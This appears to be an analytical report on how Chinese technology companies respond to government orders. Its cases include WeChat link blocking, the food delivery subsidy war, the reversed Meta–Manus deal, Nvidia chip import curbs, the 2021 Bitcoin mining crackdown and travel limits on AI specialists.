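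The usual measure is time to first effect, which for Tencent was eight days. Full compliance is harder to date because MIIT never published a list of what had to open. Tencent argued that it needed to protect users from fraud and spam, which are real problems in group chats but also a convenient reason to delay. WeChat's own rules on outside links still allow it to block some pages, such as those that press users to share them. Links are much less restricted than in 2021, but there seems to be no public test of how many WeChat blocks in late 2026 or whether it treats rivals' links like its own.

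Taobao's decision to accept WeChat Pay in 2024 probably owed as much to business as to the order. Alibaba was losing shoppers to cheaper rivals that already accepted WeChat Pay, so by then accepting it could bring in customers. If so, Alibaba carried out the slowest part of the order only once it was profitable to do so.

### The food delivery price war

JD.com, an online retailer, entered food delivery in February 2025 and offered large discounts to win customers from Alibaba and the market leader, Meituan. Both responded with their own discounts, and for a time people could get milk tea almost free.

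On 13 May 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and four other agencies summoned the three companies. SAMR summoned them again on 18 July and told them to regulate their promotions and compete rationally. On 1 August all three published promises to avoid disorderly competition, but they carried on subsidising meals.

The three platforms spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan on marketing from April to December 2025, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, which used their published accounts. CCTV estimated that they lost about 173 billion yuan in profit over the whole year, as much as the entire industry had earned in five years at its peak. The marketing figure includes the six weeks before the first summons and some spending on things other than meals, so it doesn't measure disobedience. But it shows that two interviews and a public promise did not end the price war.

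Restaurants paid for part of the platforms' discounts. In one example published by Beijing's market regulator, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for a portion of dumplings priced at 18 yuan. In another, the restaurant had to contribute at least 6 yuan to a discount before the platform added 1 yuan.

Whether the platforms disobeyed is debatable. Officials had told them to compete rationally, but had not publicly set a limit on discounts or a date for ending them. Each company could argue that its discounts were rational because the others had not stopped. A company that stopped first would lose customers to the other two, so a general request to all three was almost bound to fail without a common limit and a way to check compliance.

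Officials then moved towards formal rules, opening an inquiry into competition in the industry in January 2026. Yin's *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (2026) reports that the inquiry found many platforms had used their capital to take market share and had pressed restaurants to join subsidy schemes. On 17 June SAMR published ten draft rules. AsiaOne's *China issues draft rules on food delivery subsidy* (2026) reports that they would bar platforms from forcing merchants to join a campaign or bear its cost, and that they were open for comment until 17 July. The draft would also require platforms to publish the amount and source of their subsidies, which would give officials a figure to check.

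That was 13 months after the first summons. Xu Ke, a law professor in Beijing, told CCTV that he expected the rules to end the price war once issued. Whether SAMR has issued them in final form is unconfirmed. The rivalry had meanwhile taken other forms. In June, according to Feng, Chinese official media alleged that Meituan had paid merchants to report a competitor's irregularities.

The Straits Times' *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 regulators opened investigations into a Meituan unit, for suspected unfair competition, and an Alibaba unit, Hangzhou Taomei Aviation Service. The Alibaba unit's name suggests a travel business, and it is unconfirmed whether the Meituan case concerns food delivery. Both companies had reason to take the investigations seriously because regulators had recently fined the travel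 company Trip.com 5.2 billion yuan.

### Manus and the sale to Meta

Manus is an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks such as research and coding. Engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology reportedly developed the early version. In mid-2025 the business moved its headquarters and most of its China-based staff to Singapore. On 29 December 2025 it announced that it was joining Meta, the American owner of Facebook. Neither side published a price, and press estimates range from $2 billion to $2.5 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Meta said that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would close its operations in China.

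The move may have had little to do with Chinese regulators. Benchmark, an American investment firm, had led a $75 million funding round that spring, and the United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI. But if the sale had stood, other Chinese founders would have had a way to take their technology out of Beijing's reach.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 January | The commerce ministry says it will assess whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports, data transfers and outbound investment |
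| March | The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) questions two founders, and officials reportedly bar them from leaving China |
| 27 April | The NDRC's security review office prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |
| By 12 June | Meta cuts its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus |
| By 12 August | Tencent and other original shareholders buy Manus back |
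| 23–24 August | Manus deletes some users' data from its months under Meta |
| 1 September | Manus announces that it is independent again |

The order was a one-line statement that did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal publisher Chambers, explains how it could apply to a sale between an American and a Singaporean company. Chinese law covers "indirect" foreign investment in China, and the order referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in the Singapore company. On this reading, officials treated the research in Beijing, the move abroad and the sale as one continuous matter. The order gave no reasons, so this reading is an inference.

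If a banned deal has already closed, the rules on security reviews require the parties to dispose of the shares or assets within a set period and restore the situation before the investment. They can't appeal or sue. The Chambers article argues that a ban probably followed failed talks, because the procedure lets parties explain themselves, change their plans or accept conditions first. That seems likely, though nobody has published an account of any talks.

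Legal authority perhaps mattered less than the two founders' presence in China. The commission had summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing, where officials told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Meta also sells a lot of advertising to Chinese exporters, which gave it its own reason not to defy the order.

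The parties reversed the change of ownership. Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported in June that Meta had fully severed its ties with Manus's operations and data. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a $2 billion buyback plan by early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) then reported the repurchase. It is unknown whether officials asked Tencent to take part. Full separation took just over four months from the order of 27 April, which is fast for a company with millions of users.

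Manus said in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it had to delete what certain users had generated since 29 December 2025. These users could save a backup beforehand and restore it from 25 August, after two days without access. The company attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" and did not name China. Deleting data doesn't remove what Meta's engineers learned about the product in the months before the order, and it is unknown whether Meta kept any code. Officials could therefore reverse the change of ownership after the deal was completed, but probably not all of the transfer of knowledge that seems to have worried them.

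*The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the ban on that deal as likely the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector under rules that took effect in 2021. According to Fortune (2026), TikTok and the fashion retailer Shein also tried to distance themselves from regulators by establishing themselves in Singapore under pressure from Beijing or Washington, but neither strategy worked. Didi listed in New York against officials' reported advice and left the exchange within a year.

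### Huawei's promise to refuse

Huawei has made the strongest public promise to disobey. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, told foreign journalists in January 2019 that the company would definitely refuse if the Chinese government asked for foreign customers' data. This was a promise about a hypothetical request, addressed to customers and governments that were deciding whether to ban Huawei's equipment.

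In 2018 Huawei supported the claim by giving the American telecoms regulator a declaration from two lawyers at Zhong Lun, a large Beijing firm. The lawyers concluded that Chinese law did not let officials order an equipment maker to plant back doors or spyware in its products. They also argued that the National Intelligence Law protects companies' lawful interests and does not extend to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. The London firm Clifford Chance reviewed the declaration but said its review was not a legal opinion on Chinese law.

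In a detailed reply published in 2019, Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, argued that the declaration dealt with what the statutes authorise, while foreign governments needed to know whether Huawei could refuse officials who went beyond them. He argued that Huawei could not rely on Chinese courts to protect it in that situation. Jerome Cohen, a Chinese law specialist at New York University, said that Huawei could not resist an order from the government or the party.

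Clarke's argument is more persuasive on the practical question. The declaration also predates the 2021 Data Security Law, which imposes a duty to cooperate with police and state security agencies. But Clarke and Cohen were addressing what would happen if officials gave Huawei such an order, and neither showed that officials had ever done so.

The promise has not been publicly tested, as there is no publicly known case in which Huawei received a demand for foreign customers' data and either obeyed or refused. This is weak evidence about what Huawei has done, because the National Intelligence Law imposes secrecy. Huawei would also have a commercial reason to hide compliance and a political reason to hide a refusal.

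### Resistance since 2021

The cases involve four kinds of behaviour, which can overlap. A company can publicly refuse what officials want, do only some of it, do it late, or move out of reach by transferring its business, shares or ownership abroad.

| Case | Kind of resistance | Duration | Result | Since 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and counterfeits | Open refusal to accept a finding | Days | Regulator withdrew the white paper | No |
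| Loan data for Baihang | Partial and slow compliance | 2018 to at least 2024 | Bureau reorganised, extent of sharing unclear | Yes, began earlier |
| Link blocking | Partial, then slow compliance | September 2021 to at least 2024 | Much more open, full extent unclear | Yes |
| Food delivery subsidies | Slow compliance | May 2025 to at least mid-2026 | Draft rules | Yes |
| Manus | Moving out of reach | Mid-2025 to September 2026 | Sale reversed | Yes |
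| Huawei and customers' data | Open refusal, promised only | Since 2019 | No known order | No known test |

No large company openly refused an order in any of these cases since 2021. Executives probably concluded from the halted Ant listing and Alibaba's fine that a public quarrel would do them more harm than good. Companies may still refuse in private, since most of what is known about the resistance over credit data comes from unnamed sources. Tencent and the delivery companies had a safer option than refusing, because officials had asked for changes that the companies could promise immediately and make gradually.

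## Do orders to stop buying or running computing hardware hold?

Since 2021, Chinese officials have run two campaigns to restrict computing hardware. In the first, they ordered cryptocurrency miners to switch off their machines. In the second, which began in mid-2025, they pressed technology companies to buy fewer AI chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the world market. Most large mines seem to have closed within weeks, but many miners later restarted in secret. The chip instructions have kept most of Nvidia's H200 chips out of mainland China, although officials have changed their position several times. No large cloud company is known to have been ordered to switch off chips it was already using.

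### What officials told companies about Nvidia

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Nvidia designed weaker products for Chinese buyers, including the H20, a data centre chip, and the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that can also run AI models. The H200 is a stronger chip, useful for training models, and Washington did not let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers until late 2025. Chinese officials objected to the H20 and the H200 soon after Washington cleared each for sale.

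| Date | Instruction | Firms named | How it became known | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Explain security risks in the H20 | Nvidia | CAC statement | None known |
| August 2025 | Justify, avoid or stop H20 purchases (accounts differ) | ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | Unnamed sources | Unconfirmed |
| September 2025 | Stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel orders | ByteDance, Alibaba | Unnamed sources | Officials signalled approval of a similar card in September 2026 |
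| Autumn 2025 | Use only Chinese AI chips in new state-funded data centres | None | Unnamed sources | None known |
| November 2025 | Keep Nvidia chips out of new data centres | ByteDance | Two unnamed employees | Unconfirmed |
| January 2026 | Buy the H200 only if necessary | None | Unnamed sources | Small shipments allowed by August 2026 |

Officials published only the first of these instructions, and they addressed it to Nvidia rather than its customers. The CAC summoned the company and asked for explanations and proof, according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American experts who said the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Officials were therefore worried, or said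 they were, that a foreign government could switch off computers in China.

Reports conflict on what officials told Chinese buyers over the following weeks. According to *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, the CAC and other agencies asked Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and some smaller firms why they needed the H20 when they could buy from Chinese suppliers, but did not order them to stop. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) describes written notices that discouraged use of the chip, most strongly for government and national security work. The Information, an American technology publication, reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend Nvidia purchases altogether.

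All three accounts could be true if agencies worded the guidance differently for different firms. The disagreement also shows that compliance with window guidance is hard to measure. A company that kept buying H20s for its own chatbot would have defied the order The Information described but complied with the notices Bloomberg described. The number of H20 orders the firms cancelled is unconfirmed, and none of the reports mentions an instruction to remove H20s already in use.

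The September order was more specific. The CAC told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Vishnoi and Chan's *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says*. Bloomberg's own sources confirmed the instruction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), but asked not to be named because the decision was not public. The order's scope was uncertain. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered all Nvidia AI chips, then removed the word "all", according to a correction in Bloomberg Government's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025).

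The firms probably lost little by obeying this order. Chinese firms had shown little interest in the 6000D because they hoped Washington would allow sales of something better, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. By another account, however, several had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards and had begun testing them with Nvidia's server suppliers. Whether every firm cancelled its orders is unconfirmed.

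### Chips already installed

Officials came closest to acting against installed chips in autumn 2025, when they told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), another Reuters story, carried by Free Malaysia Today. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Reuters' sources did not say which agency issued the order, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide.

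The order could reach private firms because most Chinese data centres have received some state money. One private company had planned to use Nvidia chips in a project in a north-western province, but put it on hold before breaking ground. The 30 per cent threshold made the order easier to carry out, since a site at that stage is unlikely to be serving many customers. Removing chips there still delays future computing power and wastes some money.

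Regulators similarly barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips, The Information reports*. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips than any other Chinese firm in 2025, partly because it feared that Washington would cut off supply. The reported ban covered new sites, so the company could presumably keep using the chips in existing ones.

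By November 2025 Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from 95 per cent in 2022. American export rules caused part of that fall, and Nvidia had reason to stress its losses because it was lobbying Washington to relax the rules. The figure also covers only sales, so it leaves out the chips Nvidia had sold in earlier years, which were still running.

### The H200 at the border

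In early January 2026, officials reportedly told technology firms to pause orders for Nvidia's H200 chips (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). But Bloomberg later expected Beijing to approve imports for commercial use within the quarter, while still barring the armed forces, government agencies, state-owned enterprises and critical infrastructure, according to The Decoder. Alibaba and ByteDance were each ready to order more than 200,000 chips.

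Later that month, Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that the H200 was not allowed into the country. The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* adds that officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chip unless necessary. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now".

The customs instruction made the policy much easier to enforce. A company that has agreed to cut its purchases can still argue that each one is necessary, but it can't use chips that customs officers won't let in. Officials relied on a third party that had nothing to lose by obeying, as they did when they had Didi's apps removed.

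Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, by May 2026. In July, US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Chinese officials then relaxed the restriction slightly. By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the hardware outside the mainland, but allowed them to ship it to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system.

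By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run most of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

The stockpile is the best evidence that the import restriction has held. It also suggests that whoever paid for the chips expects officials to relent. Some H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries, though Reuters' sources described the quantities as small. By the end of October, a server with eight of the chips cost more than 6 million yuan in the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would hardly pay that much if the chips were easy to get, though growing demand for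 AI would have raised the price anyway. Import figures exclude smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, so they understate how much Nvidia hardware those firms can use.

### Exceptions and shortages

No detailed account of Chinese companies lobbying for Nvidia chips has come to light, but officials gave them several chances to do so. A firm told to buy only what is necessary, or asked to justify an order, can argue that it needs the chips. In July 2026, The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. In return, Beijing wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users' requests.

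Officials soon seemed ready to compromise on inference too. In September 2026, MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other firms for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, a newer Nvidia card that American rules allow. The ministry told some of them that the government intended to authorise the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). ByteDance wanted about a million cards because demand exceeded what Huawei and other Chinese suppliers could provide.

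By 20 October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards for over $35 billion. Stan reports that the companies planned to use them mainly for inference, which officials had wanted to reserve for Chinese chips. The cards are similar to the 6000D, which the CAC had told companies to reject 13 months earlier.

The companies may have persuaded officials to change their minds, or officials may have done so on their own because of the shortage. The three firms waited about a year, until officials signalled that they would allow purchases of a similar product, so they did not have to defy anyone. Formal approval is unconfirmed. Nvidia has also warned partners that they may receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they ordered. Commercial deliveries should start in early 2027, so the orders have not yet added any computing power.

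### How provinces cut off the miners

A Bitcoin miner runs specialised computers that make trillions of guesses at a numerical puzzle. Whoever finds an answer first adds the next block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and receives new coins. Electricity is the main running cost, and before 2021 much of the world's mining took place in parts of China where power was cheap. Some miners used coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia in winter, then trucked their machines to Sichuan and Yunnan for the rainy season, when dams there produced surplus power.

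Inner Mongolia, which had missed its energy-saving targets, acted first, announcing plans in early 2021 to close all cryptocurrency mines by the end of April. On 21 May a cabinet-level committee under Vice-Premier Liu He, who had also been involved in halting Ant's listing, called for a national crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. The call was one line in a longer statement about financial risk, and it gave no instructions on how to close a mine.

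Local energy officials issued the instructions. On 9 June, a prefecture in Xinjiang ordered the mines in one large industrial zone to stop that same day. On 18 June, Sichuan's planning and energy authorities sent power companies a list of 26 suspected mining projects and told them to cut off supply by 20 June and check their other customers for mines. Mines are easy to spot in power records because they draw the same large load day and night, while factories and offices usually use less when people go home.

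Officials did not need the miners' help to cut the power, and they could see the result immediately because a disconnected site stops drawing current. In Sichuan, the first effect came after about two days.

In September 2021, the National Development and Reform Commission and other agencies banned new cryptocurrency mines nationwide and ordered the gradual closure of existing ones. They told local governments to charge existing mines higher electricity prices until they closed. They also forbade companies to run mines under the name of data centres, which suggests that some had already done so.

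### What the Cambridge estimates show

The most widely used figures on where miners operate come from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance.

| Month | China's estimated share of world Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

China's share had already fallen a long way before the ban, as mining grew in the United States, Kazakhstan and elsewhere. It then fell to zero, but within two months it had recovered enough to make China the second-largest mining country, after the United States.

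Nobody keeps a register of mining machines, so the Cambridge researchers have to estimate where they are. Anyone can estimate the world's hashrate, the number of guesses all mining machines make each second, from how often miners add blocks to the public ledger. But the ledger doesn't show where the machines are, so the researchers use data from mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and divide the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of each member's connection, which normally reveals the country. A few pools gave Cambridge their hashrate totals by country, and the researchers applied those proportions to the whole world.

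The sample may overrepresent Chinese miners, because its pools handled only a little over a third of the world's mining and several began in China. Miners can also route their connections through another country. Cambridge warned that its figures for Germany and Ireland were probably too high for this reason, since there was little sign of large mines in either.

The reported figure of zero is almost certainly wrong, because going from nothing to 22 per cent in a month would have required miners to reinstall a huge number of machines at the height of a crackdown. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had kept working throughout, using foreign connections to hide their country, and stopped hiding it once the danger seemed to have passed.

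But most Chinese machines probably did shut down, at least for a while. The world hashrate, which is estimated without location data, roughly halved between mid-May and early July 2021, a fall close to China's estimated share before the ban. On 3 July, Bitcoin's software made its puzzle about 28 per cent easier to compensate, the largest reduction in its history. Some of the fall in hashrate may have come from miners elsewhere who quit because the price of Bitcoin had also dropped.

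China's share in September 2021 was about half what it had been in April, and the world total had not yet recovered, so the number of machines running in China had probably fallen by more than half. Many owners had shipped their machines to Kazakhstan or the United States. Those who stayed spread theirs over smaller sites, and some took power directly from small dams, where the grid company could not detect it.

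Some officials had helped miners hide. Xiao Yi, the former party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, had supported a mining company that used about a tenth of the city's electricity between 2017 and 2020. Investigators said he had local departments falsify reports and reclassify the company's power use. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. His case mostly predates the ban, but it shows that tracking electricity use can fail to expose mines, because the local government that should report them may want the business. Telecoms regulators in Jiangsu province instead looked for connections to mining pools in the autumn of 2021, and found thousands of internet addresses, including some at universities and government bodies.

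China's current share of Bitcoin mining is unconfirmed, because the Cambridge series based on pool data stops in January 2022. A later Cambridge study, published in 2025, surveyed mining companies, but miners operating illegally in China are unlikely to have responded. Hashrate Index, an industry data service, put China's share at about 14 per cent in October 2025, according to Reuters. Miners told Reuters that they were using surplus power in Xinjiang. The world hashrate was then about six times its May 2021 level. If the 14 per cent is right, China's miners were doing about twice as much computing as before the ban despite their smaller share, though on newer machines that need far less electricity for the same work.

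### Miners and cloud companies compared

Officials ordered miners to switch off their machines, but the chip restrictions only limited new purchases. A company that can't buy more chips can keep running the ones it has, so it loses only future growth and can comply while it argues for a change. An owner told to switch off machines loses current income and so has a strong reason to restart them. The chip restrictions are therefore weak evidence of how Alibaba or ByteDance would react to a demand to shut down chips that were serving customers.

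The mining ban is better evidence of what officials can do, but the government lost unusually little by shutting miners down. They employed few people, used a lot of electricity and produced something the government did not want. No Chinese hospital or bank stopped working when Sichuan cut the miners' power. A large AI data centre has customers who would complain at once, and officials in Beijing regard AI as a national priority. Officials could shut one down in much the same way, although it would run until its batteries and generators ran down, but they would need a far stronger reason.

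It would also be harder to restart a large AI training run in secret than a mining operation. Mining machines work independently and need only power and a slow internet connection, so an owner with 10,000 of them can divide them among 50 sheds. The chips in a large training run need very fast links to one another, so they are usually in one building with heavy cooling. Few companies own such buildings, and officials know where to find their managers. Inference is easier to scatter because a single server is enough to run many models, so some operators might evade a ban on running a particular model, as some miners evaded the mining ban.

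Many miners responded to the ban by leaving the country, and cloud companies can partly do the same by using data centres abroad. Officials reportedly asked them to do this with H200 chips. Keeping the chips outside the mainland protects Chinese chipmakers from competition, but Chinese power companies can't disconnect them there. To stop those machines, officials would have to rely on the company's own staff or on a foreign government.

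## Why do some orders take effect in hours and others stall for years?

Five things plausibly affect how fast an order takes effect: who has to act, how clear the order is, how much the firm loses by obeying, whether officials agree with one another, and how closely the top leadership is watching. In most of the fast cases, several of these favoured speed, so it is hard to tell which mattered. For instance, officials stopped the Ant listing in a day, but their demand was clear, the stock exchange cooperated, and a vice-premier had reportedly given written instructions. The most useful evidence comes from cases in which one firm received two demands at about the same time and met one much sooner than the other.

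### Who has to act, and how clear the order is

App stores took about a day to remove Didi's main app, while Didi took up to 18 months to make the corrections to data handling that the CAC demanded at the same time. The regulator, the company and the political climate were the same for both demands, and only the work differed. The app stores had one simple task, while Didi's engineers had many that officials could not check from outside.

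Ant's case shows the same gap. Its listing was halted in a day, but its overhaul took years and depended partly on licences from the government itself.

| Demand | Who had to act | Named act and date? | Cost to whoever had to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt Ant's listing | Shanghai exchange | Yes | Loss of a prestigious listing | One day |
| Remove Didi's main app | App stores | Yes | Very little | About a day |
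| Correct Didi's data handling | Didi's engineers | No published date | Staff time, changes to products | Up to 18 months |
| Cut power to Sichuan's miners | Power companies | Yes | Some lost sales | About two days |
| Limit chatbots in exam hours | Chatbot makers | Set hours, order unconfirmed | A few hours a day, shared with rivals | On time |
| Open links between apps | Tencent, Alibaba | Date, but no published list | Easier access for rivals | Eight days for the first change, years for the rest |
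| Supply loan records to Baihang | Mainly Ant and Tencent | None known | Valuable data | Incomplete after six years |
| End the food delivery price war | Three rival platforms | No | Customers, if the others carried on | Draft rules after 13 months |

How fast an order takes effect seems to depend more on what companies have to do than on how many are involved. At least four chatbot makers blocked exam questions on the same morning, while the credit bureau Baihang struggled for years to get records from two of its own shareholders. The number matters more when the people who must comply can hide, as the Bitcoin miners did.

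Firms also complied more readily with clear orders than with vague ones. Tencent opened its first outside links on the last day of a reported deadline, whereas the food delivery platforms, told only to "compete rationally", went on subsidising meals. But how clear an order can be depends partly on the task. An official can easily order a firm to remove an app by tonight, but can't write an equally precise order about good corporate governance.

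### What obedience costs

Tencent's response to the order on links shows how cost affects the speed of compliance, even within a single app. Tencent allowed links in one-to-one chats by the deadline but took much longer to allow shopping links in group chats, the links most useful to Alibaba. The greater risk of fraud in groups may explain some of the delay.

A firm often loses less by obeying an order if its rivals obey too. With the exam limits, firms had less reason to fear losing customers because their rivals also complied, whereas in the food delivery price war a firm that cut subsidies alone risked losing customers. A common rule can remove that fear, even if it doesn't reduce the other burdens of complying. This is one reason to expect the market regulator's draft rules on subsidies to achieve more than its two summonses.

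High cost delays an order only when the firm has some control over carrying it out. Cancelling Ant's share sale was probably the most expensive single act of compliance in these cases, but it happened almost at once because Ant could not list in Shanghai without the exchange's approval.

### When officials want different things

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes Chinese regulators as specialists with overlapping powers who compete for control. In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), she writes that Ant took advantage of this for years by calling itself a technology company to avoid rules for financial firms and by appealing to the interests of different departments.

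The same rivalry can make agencies act faster once the leadership has made its wishes known. In an interview in *How China Regulates Tech* (Hendrix 2024), Zhang said that agencies wanted to show their loyalty after the Ant listing collapsed. The competition regulator opened a case against Alibaba within two months of the collapse.

Divided authority also gives firms a reason to wait. In September 2025 the CAC told companies to reject an Nvidia card, and a year later MIIT asked them how many units of a similar card they wanted. This may have been a change of policy rather than a disagreement between agencies, but companies that expect officials to change their minds will be slow to do anything that is expensive to reverse. Local governments can obstruct orders more directly. In the city of Fuzhou, the party secretary had departments disguise a Bitcoin mine's power use.

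### Zhang's model of long laxity and sudden crackdown

Zhang's model has four groups of players, arranged in tiers: the top leadership, the regulators, the firms and the public. Its five features form the acronym HAPPY.

- Hierarchy: leaders lack the time and expertise to regulate, so they delegate to agencies whose officials depend on their superiors for promotion.
- Adaptability: leaders draw their legitimacy from growth, social stability and nationalism, and change the emphasis as conditions change.
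- Parochialism: each agency pursues narrow, short-term aims within its own field.
- Pliancy: firms obey orders but lobby to shape them, and they rarely go to court.
- Yelp: consumers, drivers and merchants have few ways to complain, so they must make a lot of noise before anyone notices.

Together these produce a cycle. While the leadership favours growth, regulators avoid strict action that might contradict it, and they pass little bad news upwards. Problems grow until a crisis or scandal brings them to the leaders' attention. The leaders then mobilise the whole bureaucracy, and agencies go too far because courts seldom restrain them. The leaders are also slow to learn of the damage, so the crackdown lasts longer than it should and ends with another abrupt change in policy. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, from the suppressed warnings in Wuhan to the lockdowns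 and their sudden end.

Her 2024 book, *High Wire*, reworks this as a "dynamic pyramid" with three features: hierarchy, volatility and fragility. Hierarchy leads to swings between lax and harsh enforcement, and this volatility leads to fragility, meaning that even well-intended measures have severe side effects. She dates the technology crackdown from late 2020 to early 2022, about 18 months.

The model is most useful for explaining when orders come. Regulators let Ant's lending grow for years and then stopped its listing within days, and Zhang accounts for both. The model may also explain why some firms could comply slowly. MIIT's order to Tencent and Alibaba to open their apps came only a few months before the crackdown eased, and Taobao did not accept WeChat Pay until 2024.

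This explanation is less useful for differences within a crackdown, such as the two halves of the Didi order. Attention from the top is also hard to observe. Outside Ant's case, the main evidence of it is usually that officials acted quickly, so using it to explain their speed would be circular.

Zhang also predicted, speaking to Hendrix, that AI regulation would stay very lax "until something really bad happened". The record since then is mixed. The CAC has required labels on AI-generated content and run campaigns against AI apps, but Zhang had already said the agency was always strict about content. Limits on AI specialists' travel fit her prediction less well, because officials began to tighten them in early 2025 without any public disaster.

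### What executives stand to lose

The heaviest legal sanction for a technology company is losing its operating licence. Officials seem to hold this sanction in reserve, since no large firm lost its licence in any of these cases. More often, they have made a company wait for a licence, as they did with Ant's financial holding company.

Fines are large in absolute terms but often small compared with the losses when investors sell. The competition regulator announced its Alibaba investigation in one sentence on Christmas Eve 2020. Zhang told Hendrix that Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 per cent the next trading day, wiping out over $100 billion. The fine four months later was $2.8 billion, and the shares rose because investors had feared worse. Zhang believes the regulator meant to cause the fall, since it had not announced investigations this way before. Whether or not she is right,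 executives at other companies could see that an announcement alone might cause such losses.

Personal fines probably deter few executives of large firms. The CAC's fines on Didi's two leaders were tiny compared with the stock options that the company's senior managers had awarded themselves.

Detention is far more frightening, but little public evidence connects it with disobeyed directives. Bao Fan, a banker who arranged many Chinese technology deals, disappeared in February 2023, and his company later said he was cooperating with an investigation. Nothing public suggests that he had defied an order. His case could still make other executives more careful, because they can't know exactly what he did wrong.

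### Limits on travel

Chinese officials have increasingly restricted the movements of AI specialists. In early 2025 they told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). Anyone who went anyway was told to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. Officials feared that travellers would reveal technical secrets, or that the United States would have them detained as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at US request. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes these as warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, with no formal ban.

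Some staff at the AI company DeepSeek also had to hand in their passports, The Decoder reports, although it is unclear whether the company or the state required it.

By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that founders, researchers and executives doing important AI work, at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. China had long imposed such limits on academics and managers of state-owned firms, but seldom on people at private companies. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. It is unclear how many families this covers.

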